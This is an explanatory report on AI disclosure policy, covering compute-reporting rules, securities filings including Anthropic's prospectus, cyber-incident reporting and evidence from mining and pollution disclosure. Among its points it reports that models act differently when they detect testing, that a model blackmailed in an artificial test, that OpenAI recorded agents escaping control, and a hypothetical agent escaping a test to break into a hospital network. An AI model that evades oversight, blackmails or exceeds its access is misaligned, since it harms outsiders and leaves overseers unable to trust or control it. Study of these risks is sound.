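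AGORA's copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, collected in March 2025, still listed the rule as proposed, and no final version appears to have followed. The rule's identity checks rest on an order from January 2021. Its duty to report AI training came from a later order, which Trump revoked, so that duty now has much weaker legal support.

The department took another approach to cloud computing in an export rule that came into force on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence when a supplier knows that its advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world. According to the law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier that can't get information about a data centre's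 customers must presume a prohibited use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that operators may need to find out who their customers' customers are.

The BIS rule applies above about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At 40% of their theoretical speed, that many chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. So the rule will make data centres learn a lot about customers who are far from a frontier training run. It is meant to keep computing power from particular countries, and officials will learn little from a licence application about whether a model is dangerous. An American developer could still carry out its largest run without reporting it.

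It may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the department used to advise that export controls did not cover the service of providing computing power. The department had also backed a bill to give it authority over that service, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority.

### What governments, rivals and the public would do with the information

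Governments can make the most use of advance notice. They can book expert testers, ask how a company will protect the model's weights and prepare the agencies that would deal with a dangerous capability. They can do all this without knowing in advance exactly what the model will do.

But a government may want the model for itself, which is the problem of independence that Kolt and colleagues raised. The Commerce Department argued openly in its draft that the reports would help officials decide whether to stimulate the development of such models, and which ones were secure enough for defence products. The reports would also have covered dangerous abilities, so the draft was partly a safety measure. Still, officials who hope to buy a model have less reason to ask its developer to slow down.

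Officials would also have to keep the information safe. A list of planned runs and the locations of the largest clusters would be valuable to foreign spies. The department called the data "extremely sensitive", but its draft had companies send their first notice of a planned run by email. Anderljung and colleagues recommend collecting only what is clearly necessary, limiting how long officials keep it and letting only a few people see it. The dates, expected compute and security arrangements of a planned run would probably be enough to start with.

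Rivals would gain the most from information published before a training run. They could work out when a competitor's next model was likely to appear and how much the competitor was spending on it, and might rush their own work in response. This is a good reason to reject the widest version of Belfield's proposal, under which the public might see training plans. After release, the information is less useful to rivals because they can test the model and make their own estimates.

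Developers now publish little about compute even then. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 withheld the model's size, hardware and training compute, citing competition and safety. Meta and DeepSeek gave the figures above, but for models whose weights they released, so anyone could inspect those models anyway. The 2025 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which academic researchers score developers' openness, found that training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

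The public therefore relies on outside estimates such as Epoch AI's. When a company has published the number of parameters and tokens, researchers can use the formula. Otherwise they can multiply the number of chips by the full speed of each chip, the share of that speed the company achieves and the length of the run. For 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 days at 40% of full speed, this gives about 3 × 10^26 operations. If researchers know only that the run lasted 60 to 120 days at 30% to 50% of full speed, the estimate ranges from 1.6 × 10^26 to 5.2 × 10^26.

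An estimate this rough can still show that a model passed California's threshold, but it is much less useful for a run near the threshold. Researchers usually can't make an estimate until a company has announced the model or said something about its hardware. Company filings can add clues, such as the computing contracts in a prospectus.

A sensible rule would require the company to give governments its training plan in confidence, then publish a range for the compute used, such as 10^26 to 3 × 10^26 operations, when it releases the model. Rivals would learn little that they couldn't estimate. Researchers could check the range against the company's hardware and question any company whose model was clearly above a legal threshold but which did not appear to be following the law.

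### Dangerous models below the threshold

The main objection to compute thresholds is that a dangerous model may take too little compute to reach them. This is a real concern, since DeepSeek reported that its V3 model came close to leading American models with a third of the compute that triggers the EU notice. Better data and methods keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability. A small specialised model can be dangerous too. Anderljung and colleagues describe a drug-discovery system that produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, when researchers asked it for toxic molecules.

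Defenders of thresholds reply that the government uses compute only to decide which developers to question. On this view, nobody has to believe that every model trained with more than 10^26 operations is dangerous or that every smaller one is safe. Answering an unnecessary set of questions takes a large developer a few hundred hours of staff time, and the government can stop there if the answers are reassuring.

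This reply works for large models that turn out to be harmless, but not for dangerous models below the threshold, because officials never question their developers. For general-purpose models, this gap matters less if a new ability usually appears first in a very large model and only later in cheap ones. Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on new results within one to two years. If officials learn about the ability from the first developer, they have that time to prepare for other models that have it. The argument fails if a new method lets a small developer produce the ability first.

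Lawmakers can extend reporting to some smaller models without requiring it of every small company. Biden's order set its threshold for biological models a thousand times lower than the general one. The European Commission can add a model trained with less than 10^25 operations to its list on other grounds, such as its abilities or number of users, but officials first have to notice the model. Both approaches would miss some models, so officials would still need incident reports about smaller ones.

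## What do investors learn, and can they act on it?

Investors learn about AI risk through securities law, which is much older than any AI act and protects people who buy shares from false or incomplete information. Misled shareholders sometimes recover hundreds of millions of dollars from a company, far more than California's AI penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But securities law compensates people for losing money on shares, and most of the people an AI accident could hurt don't own shares in the company.

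### How disclosure disciplines a company

The central idea is materiality. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court said that the materiality of an event that may never happen depends on both its probability and its expected size relative to the company's whole business.

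A company must answer the questions on the SEC's forms and add whatever is needed to keep its other statements from misleading people, but it doesn't have to publish every material fact as soon as it learns it. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence does not violate the SEC's main rule against misleading statements.

The law is stricter when a company first sells shares to the public. The company must file a Form S-1, which contains the prospectus and describes the main risks to the investment. Buyers can then sue over a material falsehood, or the omission of a required fact, without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sell the shares are also liable unless they investigated with reasonable care. Anthropic had 22 such banks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable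 Catastrophic AI Incident*, so each had a financial reason to question what the company wrote.

Honest disclosure can change how managers behave, because bad news lowers the share price. A lower price makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and reduces the value of the managers' own shares. If the company hid the bad news and the price falls when it comes out, shareholders can sue for their losses. These pressures apply only when the news is bad for the company itself.

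### When a catastrophe is a small financial risk

Suppose a developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance this year of causing an accident that does $10 trillion of damage to other people and bankrupts the company.

- Expected loss to outsiders: 0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion
- Expected loss to shareholders: 0.001 × $1.5 trillion = $1.5 billion

The shareholders' expected loss is 0.1% of the company's value, or about eight cents on an $83 share. A $5 billion safeguard that removed the danger would be worth the money to society but not to the shareholders. If the accident did $100 trillion of damage instead, the outsiders' expected loss would be ten times as high, but the shareholders' would stay the same because they can't lose more than they invested. Under the *Basic* test, a company could plausibly conclude that a risk of this size was immaterial.

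The problem is stranger when the risk is extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) discussed how Anthropic's lawyers would word such a risk. A commentary on the small site The State of AI suggested that a warning about extinction was either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error, since securities law is written as if the worst outcome is financial. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, comparing Anthropic's shares with its bonds in his newsletter thezvi, pointed out that both perform identically if AI kills everyone, so the possibility gives investors no reason to prefer one to the other.

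The best reply is that many investors hold shares in companies across the economy. A pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would bear part of a $10 trillion loss through its other holdings, so it has a reason to want the $5 billion safeguard even if the safeguard lowers the developer's profits. The fund would need specific information and enough votes to act on it.

Other laws can also turn harm to outsiders into a cost for the company. Securities disclosure works best when regulators and courts already make dangerous conduct expensive. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that restricted the company's best products for more than two weeks, and any investor would want to know about such a risk.

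### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft S-1. SEC staff review such drafts privately and may ask a company to say more about its risks. Anthropic submitted five confidential amendments before it published the filing on 26 October, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company, so in early December outsiders still couldn't see whether the staff had asked about safety.

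Risk factors took up 93 of the 335 pages (28%) in Anthropic's public filing, as the Associated Press reported in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI and listed in June, had used about 38 of 277 pages (14%), according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The comparison doesn't prove that Anthropic was twice as candid, because SpaceX also had rockets and satellites to describe. A long risk section also gives a company legal protection, since buyers can sue over a missing warning but rarely over an unnecessary one.

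In its IPO filing, Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it or let it run with a high degree of autonomy. It also warned that progress might outrun its ability to evaluate and safeguard new models, now that its models help with its own research. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a related risk from the filing, that models might pass on to their successors flaws that would be hard to detect or remove. Some abilities may also go unnoticed until a model is on sale, according to passages quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*.

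AI models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better when they do. In a draft that Reuters saw in September, Anthropic wrote that this awareness "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Shareholders should therefore discount good test results in a system card, though they can't tell from this statement by how much.

Anthropic also wrote that any single insurer, and potentially "the insurance industry in the aggregate," might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. If insurers can't cover the worst accidents, their premiums will reflect only the smaller ones, and victims or the state will bear most of the cost of a catastrophe.

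The September draft described safety work as "resource-intensive", with unclear returns, and said that it competes with computing power and talent for limited funds. It gave no spending figure, and the October version doesn't appear to add one. Anthropic separately said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety in a sample week in July. That number would be more useful in a prospectus, where buyers could compare it with later years and sue if it were false. The filing also doesn't appear to estimate the probability of catastrophe, although Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had publicly put the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade above 10%.

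Gaps in the financial disclosures didn't last as long. The National Law Review reported that a table of Anthropic's contractual obligations was still blank on 26 October. A week later, an amended filing put the total at $895.4 billion. Anthropic had a reason to hurry, because under accounting rules its June financial statements would have become too old to use on 13 November. No rule requires safety evidence or sets a date when it becomes too old to use.

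### Candour or boilerplate?

Brian Mulberry, of Zacks Investment Management, told the Associated Press that this level of transparency is one of the great things about American capital markets. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. He called this a governance issue rather than an ordinary technology risk.

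One sceptic, a Los Angeles Times columnist, wrote in *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) that the filing took conjecture and aspiration a little further than most but was still "a fair example of the genre". Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, noted that companies going public commonly list a wide range of risks. Mowshowitz read the filing closely and found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treated alignment mostly as an everyday engineering problem and played down the danger "quite a lot".

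Both sides can cite the same sentences in Anthropic's filing. Few companies, if any, had told investors that their kind of product might end humanity, and Anthropic's lawyers could easily have left this out. But The State of AI had predicted that the filing would describe catastrophe in regulatory and reputational terms, and it largely did. Anthropic wrote, for example, that failing to keep up with its models' development could increase the likelihood of "safety incidents, regulatory intervention, or reputational harm". This presents a safety incident as one more thing that might hurt the business. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* found that Anthropic treated AI sentience the same way, listing it as a commercial risk because recognition of it could bring new restrictions.

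Mowshowitz's argument is stronger on substance. An investor could read all 93 pages and learn that Anthropic worries about losing control of its models, but not whether that risk rose or fell over the past year. The prospectus is useful mainly as a record that people can quote if Anthropic later tells a legislature that a danger described there is far-fetched.

### What moved the price

Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). The company raised a record $81.3 billion, compared with SpaceX's $75 billion in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026).

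Even with a strong debut, the share price might already have reflected the warnings, which Anthropic's leaders had been making in public for years. But other price movements in 2026 suggest that investors care much more about growth. Anthropic's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in August to about $1.5 trillion by late October, which Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* attributed to slowing sales and cheaper competitors. In September, after Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called for slower development, the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $600 billion in two days. Hindustan Times reports that shares recovered partly because Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman stressed that slower development would not mean less investment.

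Investors may penalize AI companies more for caution than for danger. Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less careful competitors. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, so delaying a new model by even a few months would be costly.

Shareholders who wanted Anthropic to be more cautious couldn't force it to be. The seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the vote, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. This arrangement also stops impatient shareholders from forcing the company to cut corners, which was probably much of the point. Both kinds of shareholder can still sell their shares.

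On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to pace the training and deployment of models for as long as safety required. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Mowshowitz had read the prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow down on its own if the rest of the industry didn't. The two positions are compatible, since a company may hold back one unsafe model without slowing its overall research. Still, a shareholder would struggle to sue over the promise, because courts usually treat broad statements of good intentions as too vague for investors to rely on.

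### What private companies need not say

Anthropic did not have to make any of these filings until it sold shares to the public, and OpenAI still does not have to. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns. A private company must not lie to people who buy its shares, but it can give them information under contract and tell everyone else nothing. Large investors may negotiate access to safety results, but the company's customers and neighbours lack the leverage to do so.

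Some of a private company's secrets come out through its business partners. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, a report from a marketplace for private shares, notes that SpaceX's filing revealed a computing contract between Anthropic and xAI, reportedly worth $1.25 billion a month, while Anthropic was still private. SpaceX had to describe the contract because it mattered to SpaceX's revenue, but that reason would not have required it to disclose a dangerous test result at Anthropic.

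Google, Meta, SpaceX and Anthropic now answer to public shareholders, but OpenAI, which counted more than 80 cases of losing control of its agents, does not. A safety rule that relied only on SEC filings would miss the company with the largest known number of incidents. It would also give any developer with something to hide another reason to stay private.

### Four business days to report a hack

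Public companies must also report certain events between their regular filings, on a document called Form 8-K. Since December 2023, Item 1.05 of that form has covered cybersecurity incidents. It works in steps:

1. The company discovers an incident and must decide "without unreasonable delay" whether it is material.
2. If it is, the company has four business days from that decision to file.
3. The filing describes the incident's nature, scope and timing, and its actual or likely effect on the company. The company can leave out technical details that would hinder its response.
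4. If the company doesn't yet know something the form asks for, it says so and amends the filing later.

The deadline runs from the date a company decides that a break-in is material, so the company has some control over when it starts. A company that discovered a break-in on 1 June and took three weeks to judge it material would still be on time if it filed four business days later, provided that three weeks was reasonable.

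The US attorney general can delay a filing by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay lasts up to 30 days and a second can add 30 more. In extraordinary cases involving national security, a third can add up to 60, bringing the total to 120 days. In April 2024, AT&T learned that hackers had copied call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved two delays, and the company told the public on 12 July, 12 weeks after it found out.

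AT&T's filing also shows how narrow a financial test can be. The company wrote that the theft had not materially affected its operations and that it didn't expect a material effect on its finances. That may well have been right, since revealing whom people call needn't cost a telephone company much, even though it can endanger a journalist's source or an abused spouse.

In the rule's first months, several companies filed under Item 1.05 without having found their incidents material. Microsoft did so in January 2024 after Russian state hackers read some of its executives' email. That May, the head of the SEC's corporate finance division asked companies to file such reports under Item 8.01 instead, so that investors could tell which incidents were serious. The law firm Paul Hastings counted 75 cyber disclosures by 48 companies in roughly the first year, and found that fewer than one in ten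 described a material impact. Companies seem to have filed early to be safe, and investors learned little from many of the filings.

Five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal Item 1.05 in May 2025. They argued that early publicity interferes with confidential work to protect critical infrastructure, and that criminals use the rule to pressure victims. A ransomware gang had already done this in November 2023, before the rule took effect, when it reported the software company MeridianLink to the SEC for not disclosing the gang's attack. The SEC does not appear to have repealed the rule, and CNA's explainer still described the four-day duty as current law in September 2026.

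Anthropic became subject to Item 1.05, the SEC's rule on disclosing cybersecurity incidents, when it listed, but the rule is poorly suited to rogue agents. It defines an incident as an unauthorised occurrence on or through the company's own systems that endangers those systems or the information in them. If a listed developer's agent escaped from a test and broke into a hospital's network, the escape might count as an incident at the developer. The harm to the hospital would matter for the filing only to the extent that it might cost the developer money.

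### Punishing misleading statements

The SEC can bring a case when a company misleads investors about security. In 2018 Altaba, formerly Yahoo, paid $35 million because it had failed for nearly two years to disclose a huge data breach. In October 2024, four technology companies paid between $990,000 and $4 million each over what they had told investors about a Russian espionage campaign. Unisys, which paid the most, had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew intruders had already taken gigabytes of its data.

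The hackers in that campaign had entered through software made by SolarWinds, and the SEC's case against SolarWinds was much less successful. In October 2023 the commission sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had overstated the company's security for years and then played down the attack. In July 2024 a federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, dismissed most of the claims. He let the SEC pursue its claim that a security statement on the company's website was false, because employees had described much weaker practices internally. But he found that the risk warnings in SolarWinds' SEC filings were adequate, and that its first reports of the attack were not misleading given how little it knew then. The SEC dropped the rest of the case in November 2025.

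The ruling gives AI companies a reason to keep their prospectuses vague. SolarWinds' broad warnings protected it, but it nearly went to trial over its specific claim about good practice. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise a company to warn investors about everything and promise as little as possible.

Shareholders have had more success against companies that present past events as future possibilities. Google found in 2018 that a fault in its social network had exposed users' data, but its parent Alphabet told investors that its risk factors hadn't materially changed. An appeals court let shareholders sue in 2021, and Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. Anthropic warned investors that its models *could* show behaviour resembling blackmail, though its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 had already reported blackmail in an artificial test. Because that result was public, a claim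 that investors were misled would probably fail. Such a claim would be more likely to succeed against a developer that had kept the result private.

The SEC has also pursued false claims about AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 after claiming to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC issued an order against Presto Automation, without a fine, for telling investors that its AI took drive-through restaurant orders without human help when most orders needed a person. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers in the Philippines did the work. Nate was a private company, and private companies are also barred from lying to investors.

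All of these companies exaggerated what their AI could do. The same law would apply to a developer that falsely told investors it monitored every agent, but proving the claim false would require internal records. The SEC can demand such records and pays rewards to insiders whose tips lead to large penalties, so it is better able to check the claim than most readers of a system card.

### Should companies report AI events to investors?

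Ilan Strauss, Tim O'Reilly and colleagues, who study AI disclosure at the Social Science Research Council, have proposed that companies disclose AI events to investors as well. Item 1.05 is an obvious template. A listed company would file a short notice within days of a serious AI failure and amend it as the investigation continued. Such a rule could cover harm that a company's own AI agent does to others, which the cyber rule handles badly. It would also apply to companies that use AI in banking or medicine, whereas the state laws bind only frontier developers.

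The rule's effect would depend on which events companies had to report. If they had to report only financially material events, they could leave out a frightening near miss that cost nothing. If they had to report every event of a listed kind, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems, the rule would work better as a safety measure but would be harder to defend as protection for investors. A company might challenge it in court, arguing that the SEC had exceeded its authority, and Congress could answer that objection only by passing a law.

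An AI rule could avoid helping attackers by copying the cyber rule's exemptions for technical details and national security. The rule might also discourage companies from looking for problems, which is harder to address. A developer that searches its test logs and finds intrusions, as Anthropic did, would have to publish them, while one that never searches would have nothing to file. The rule would therefore need to include a duty to monitor.

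Even a four-day deadline would be too slow for the victims of an attack. Filings about AI events could inform shareholders and create a public record, provided the developer had already told the victims and the authorities.

### The mine-safety experiment

Mining provides good evidence that putting safety information in financial reports can change what companies do. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 people. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act that required mine owners registered with the SEC to include their safety records in their quarterly and annual reports. They also had to file a Form 8-K within four business days of receiving an order over an imminent danger.

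Federal inspectors collected the records, and the mine-safety agency was already publishing them online. This allowed Hans Christensen, Eric Floyd, Lisa Yao Liu and Mark Maffett to run an unusually clean test, which they reported in *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (2017). If safety improved, the cause could hardly be that the information had become available for the first time.

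They compared mines whose owners were registered with the SEC with mines whose owners were not, before and after the rule. The second group shows what would probably have happened anyway, as technology improved and inspectors grew stricter. A simplified example with invented numbers shows the method. Suppose injuries fell from 100 to 70 at the first group of mines and from 100 to 80 at the second:

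(70 ÷ 100) ÷ (80 ÷ 100) − 1 = −12.5%

The new rule would then get the credit for a 12.5% fall, and not for the whole 30%.

In the real data, citations for safety violations fell by about 11% and injuries by about 13% at the affected mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity fell by about 0.9%, which suggests that the mines gave up some output to work more safely. The researchers thought greater awareness of the records was a likely explanation. An analyst who would never search a government database may notice a table of violations in an annual report, and the executive who has to sign the report may notice it too.

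The method assumes that the two groups of mines would otherwise have followed similar trends. After Upper Big Branch, inspectors might have paid special attention to large listed companies, which could explain some of the improvement. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that repeating public information in a financial filing is pointless.

AI companies differ from mines in ways that would weaken the effect. Government inspectors counted the mines' violations under common definitions, while AI developers mostly find, define and count their own incidents. Mining injuries are also frequent enough to show a trend, and they happen to the company's own workers, whom it has to compensate. A table of small incidents could help managers notice careless testing, but a low count would be weak evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely.

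As an easy first step, the SEC could copy the mining rule closely and require listed developers to list the safety incidents they have already made public in one table in their annual reports, with dates and the number of outside organisations affected. The table would give attackers no new information, and executives would have to sign a document that showed whether the numbers were rising.

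## What does publication change?

Mine owners' safety records were already on a government website when Congress required the owners to report them to investors too. AI developers also publish many documents that nobody is required to read, including system cards, safety frameworks and accounts of incidents. Publishing a document can make a company behave more safely, but only if somebody reads it and responds in a way the company notices.

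In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) studied 18 examples of what they call "targeted transparency", in which a government makes companies publish particular facts to reduce a particular risk. They concluded that the published information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to consumers, investors, workers and local residents.

### How readers are supposed to change a company

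Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), in *The Political Economy of Transparency*, describe a cycle with six steps:

1. A government requires companies to disclose something.
2. The companies publish the new information.
3. Readers notice it, understand it and weigh it against other things they care about.
4. Readers change what they do, for instance by buying elsewhere.
5. The companies notice the change and work out the reason for it.
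6. The companies respond, ideally by reducing the risk.

Disclosure can change people's behavior and still fail to achieve its purpose. Congress wanted nutrition labels to reduce heart disease, but many shoppers used them to lose weight. A shopper who switches to biscuits with fewer calories and more saturated fat has responded to the label without becoming any healthier.

Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County show how publication can change what both customers and businesses do. Since 1997, restaurants have had to display an A, B or C from the health inspector in the window. Customers see the grade as they decide whether to eat there, understand it immediately and can usually walk to another restaurant. Owners soon notice if a C loses them customers. Fung and colleagues cite research which found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C. Hygiene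 improved, and fewer people went to hospital with food-related illnesses.

Hospital report cards did much worse. Few patients knew about them, and most relied on their doctors, friends and family instead. Many had no real choice of hospital. Fung and colleagues compared eight American disclosure systems and judged three highly effective, three moderately effective and two, including the hospital report cards, ineffective.

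AI disclosure resembles the hospital cards more than the restaurant grades. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety information, so the first two steps mostly hold. The third is weak for ordinary users. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 is about 120 pages long, and developers choose many of their own tests, so someone who reads two companies' system cards may still be unable to compare them.

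The fourth step is weaker still, because the person choosing a model usually isn't the person at risk. A customer who switches to a safer model gives up some convenience, but if the switch helps prevent an attack on a power grid, almost all of the benefit goes to other people. Even if many customers did switch, the developer would struggle at the fifth step to tell whether they left because of safety or because a rival charged less.

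### The Toxics Release Inventory

Pollution has the same problem, since the people who breathe a factory's fumes are rarely its customers. After a chemical accident in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory. For every year since 1987, American manufacturers have had to report how many pounds of each listed chemical every factory released into the air, water and land. They may estimate these amounts instead of measuring them.

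Investors reacted when the government published the first figures in June 1989. James Hamilton measured the reaction in *Pollution as News* (1995) with an event study, which compares a share's actual return on the day of some news with the return that its usual relationship to the market would predict:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share would normally have risen by 0.5% that day but rose by only 0.2%, its abnormal return was −0.3%. Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of about $4.1 million in market value that day. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that those whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industries.

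This fits the cycle well, but it doesn't prove that shareholders caused the cuts. A company with shocking figures also had to deal with reporters and regulators. According to Fung and colleagues, the investors' reaction was short-lived, and researchers found no apparent effect on house prices. The most important readers were legislators and federal environmental officials, who had wanted stricter rules for years but lacked reliable data to support them. Some manufacturers promised drastic cuts nearly a year before the first figures came out, presumably because they could guess how people would react.

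Reported chemical releases fell by nearly half by the late 1990s, but not all of that fall was real. Some companies changed how they estimated or defined a release. Others replaced a listed chemical with an unlisted one that may have been more toxic. In 2006 Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared companies' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops did not always appear in the readings.

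The unit of measurement was also a problem. Journalists ranked the "worst polluters" by weight, although a pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another. This gave managers a reason to cut the heaviest releases first, even if others were more harmful. A public ranking of AI developers by number of incidents would have the same flaw, and a company could lower its total by counting several related escapes as one.

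### One press release and 210 inspections

The best evidence that publicity itself changes behaviour comes from workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases nationally about workplaces with serious violations. It sent them to local news outlets and trade publications whenever a penalty passed a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region.

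*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used OSHA's penalty cutoff for press releases as a natural experiment. Where the cutoff is $40,000, a factory with a $41,000 penalty gets a press release and one with a $39,000 penalty does not, though the two are probably about equally dangerous. Johnson compared what happened around workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. If the neighbours of the publicised factories improved more, publicity was the likely reason. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) uses the same cutoff and adds that OSHA's policy did not also introduce rewards or new protections for whistleblowers, which would have made it harder to attribute the result to publicity.

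*Regulation by shaming* (American Economic Association, 2020) found that after a press release about one workplace's violations, other companies' workplaces within about three miles had 73% fewer violations. Earlier research had found that an ordinary inspection reduces later violations at the inspected site by 48%, so the reduction from a neighbour's bad publicity was about one and a half times as large.

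Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to match the effect of one press release. The estimate adds up improvements across many workplaces, so it is less certain than the local result. Johnson told the trade magazine Safety+Health (*‘Regulation by Shaming’*) that the estimate rested on some assumptions, and mentioned about 311 inspections of other workplaces in the same industry within 31 miles after a release.

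Johnson also works through a measurement problem in an appendix. Researchers see violations only at workplaces that OSHA inspects, and a press release might change which ones it inspects. Injuries fell too, which makes it harder to attribute the whole result to a change in inspections.

The improvement appeared only in areas with strong unions, probably because bad publicity helps workers demand safer conditions and unions help them press those demands. AI companies are not heavily unionised, but their researchers have scarce skills and can leave for a rival. Staff may therefore be one of the most powerful audiences for a published safety failure, though nobody has tested this the way Johnson tested press releases.

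The same effect on neighbours has occurred at least once in AI, when news of the Hugging Face attack prompted Anthropic to search its own test logs. But AI has no equivalent of OSHA, whose inspectors found the violations themselves and whose press releases gave local reporters material they could use.

### How much developers publish

Academic researchers have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering subjects such as training data, computing power, risks and use after release. It was still the latest edition when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026.

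| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 |
| 2024 | 58 |
| 2025 | 41 |

The averages are not directly comparable, because changes in method explain part of both the rise and the fall. In 2024 the researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and those assessed in both years published new information on about 17 indicators each. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy.

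Some of the decline is real, though. The new indicators applied to every company, yet Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Some companies also stopped publishing some information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

The three highest scorers, IBM (95), Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits the theory, because corporate buyers can have their lawyers ask for documents and can take their contracts elsewhere. The large frontier developers scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

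The index doesn't measure safety, so it doesn't show that IBM's models are the safest. Companies tended to publish the results of tests for capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much the tests overlapped with its training data, which matters because a model can score well on questions it was trained on.

System cards can also become outdated, because developers keep changing models after release. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine providers in August on how well they disclose such changes. The providers averaged 44% of the available points, with Meta lowest at 8 points and OpenAI highest at 23. A customer may therefore be relying on a card for a model that now behaves differently.

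### What the safety frameworks promise

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks in December 2025 on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised much more without devising new commitments.

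One criterion covers publishing information about risks, and another covers sharing information with other companies and governments:

| Company | Overall | Publishing risk information | Sharing with companies and governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 75% | 90% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 75% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 50% | 90% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| Amazon | 18% | 50% | 75% |

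In its framework, OpenAI promised to disclose a good deal to the public but did not specify what it would tell governments. Google DeepMind listed what it might share but named the recipients only vaguely, as in "appropriate government authorities". Anthropic and G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, specified which information would go to whom. SaferAI, where the graders worked, had helped G42 write its framework, so readers may want to discount G42's score a little.

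These grades measure written promises, not conduct. OpenAI has let the US government test its models since 2024, regardless of what its framework left out. The grades also apply to the 2025 documents, so they don't reflect Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy.

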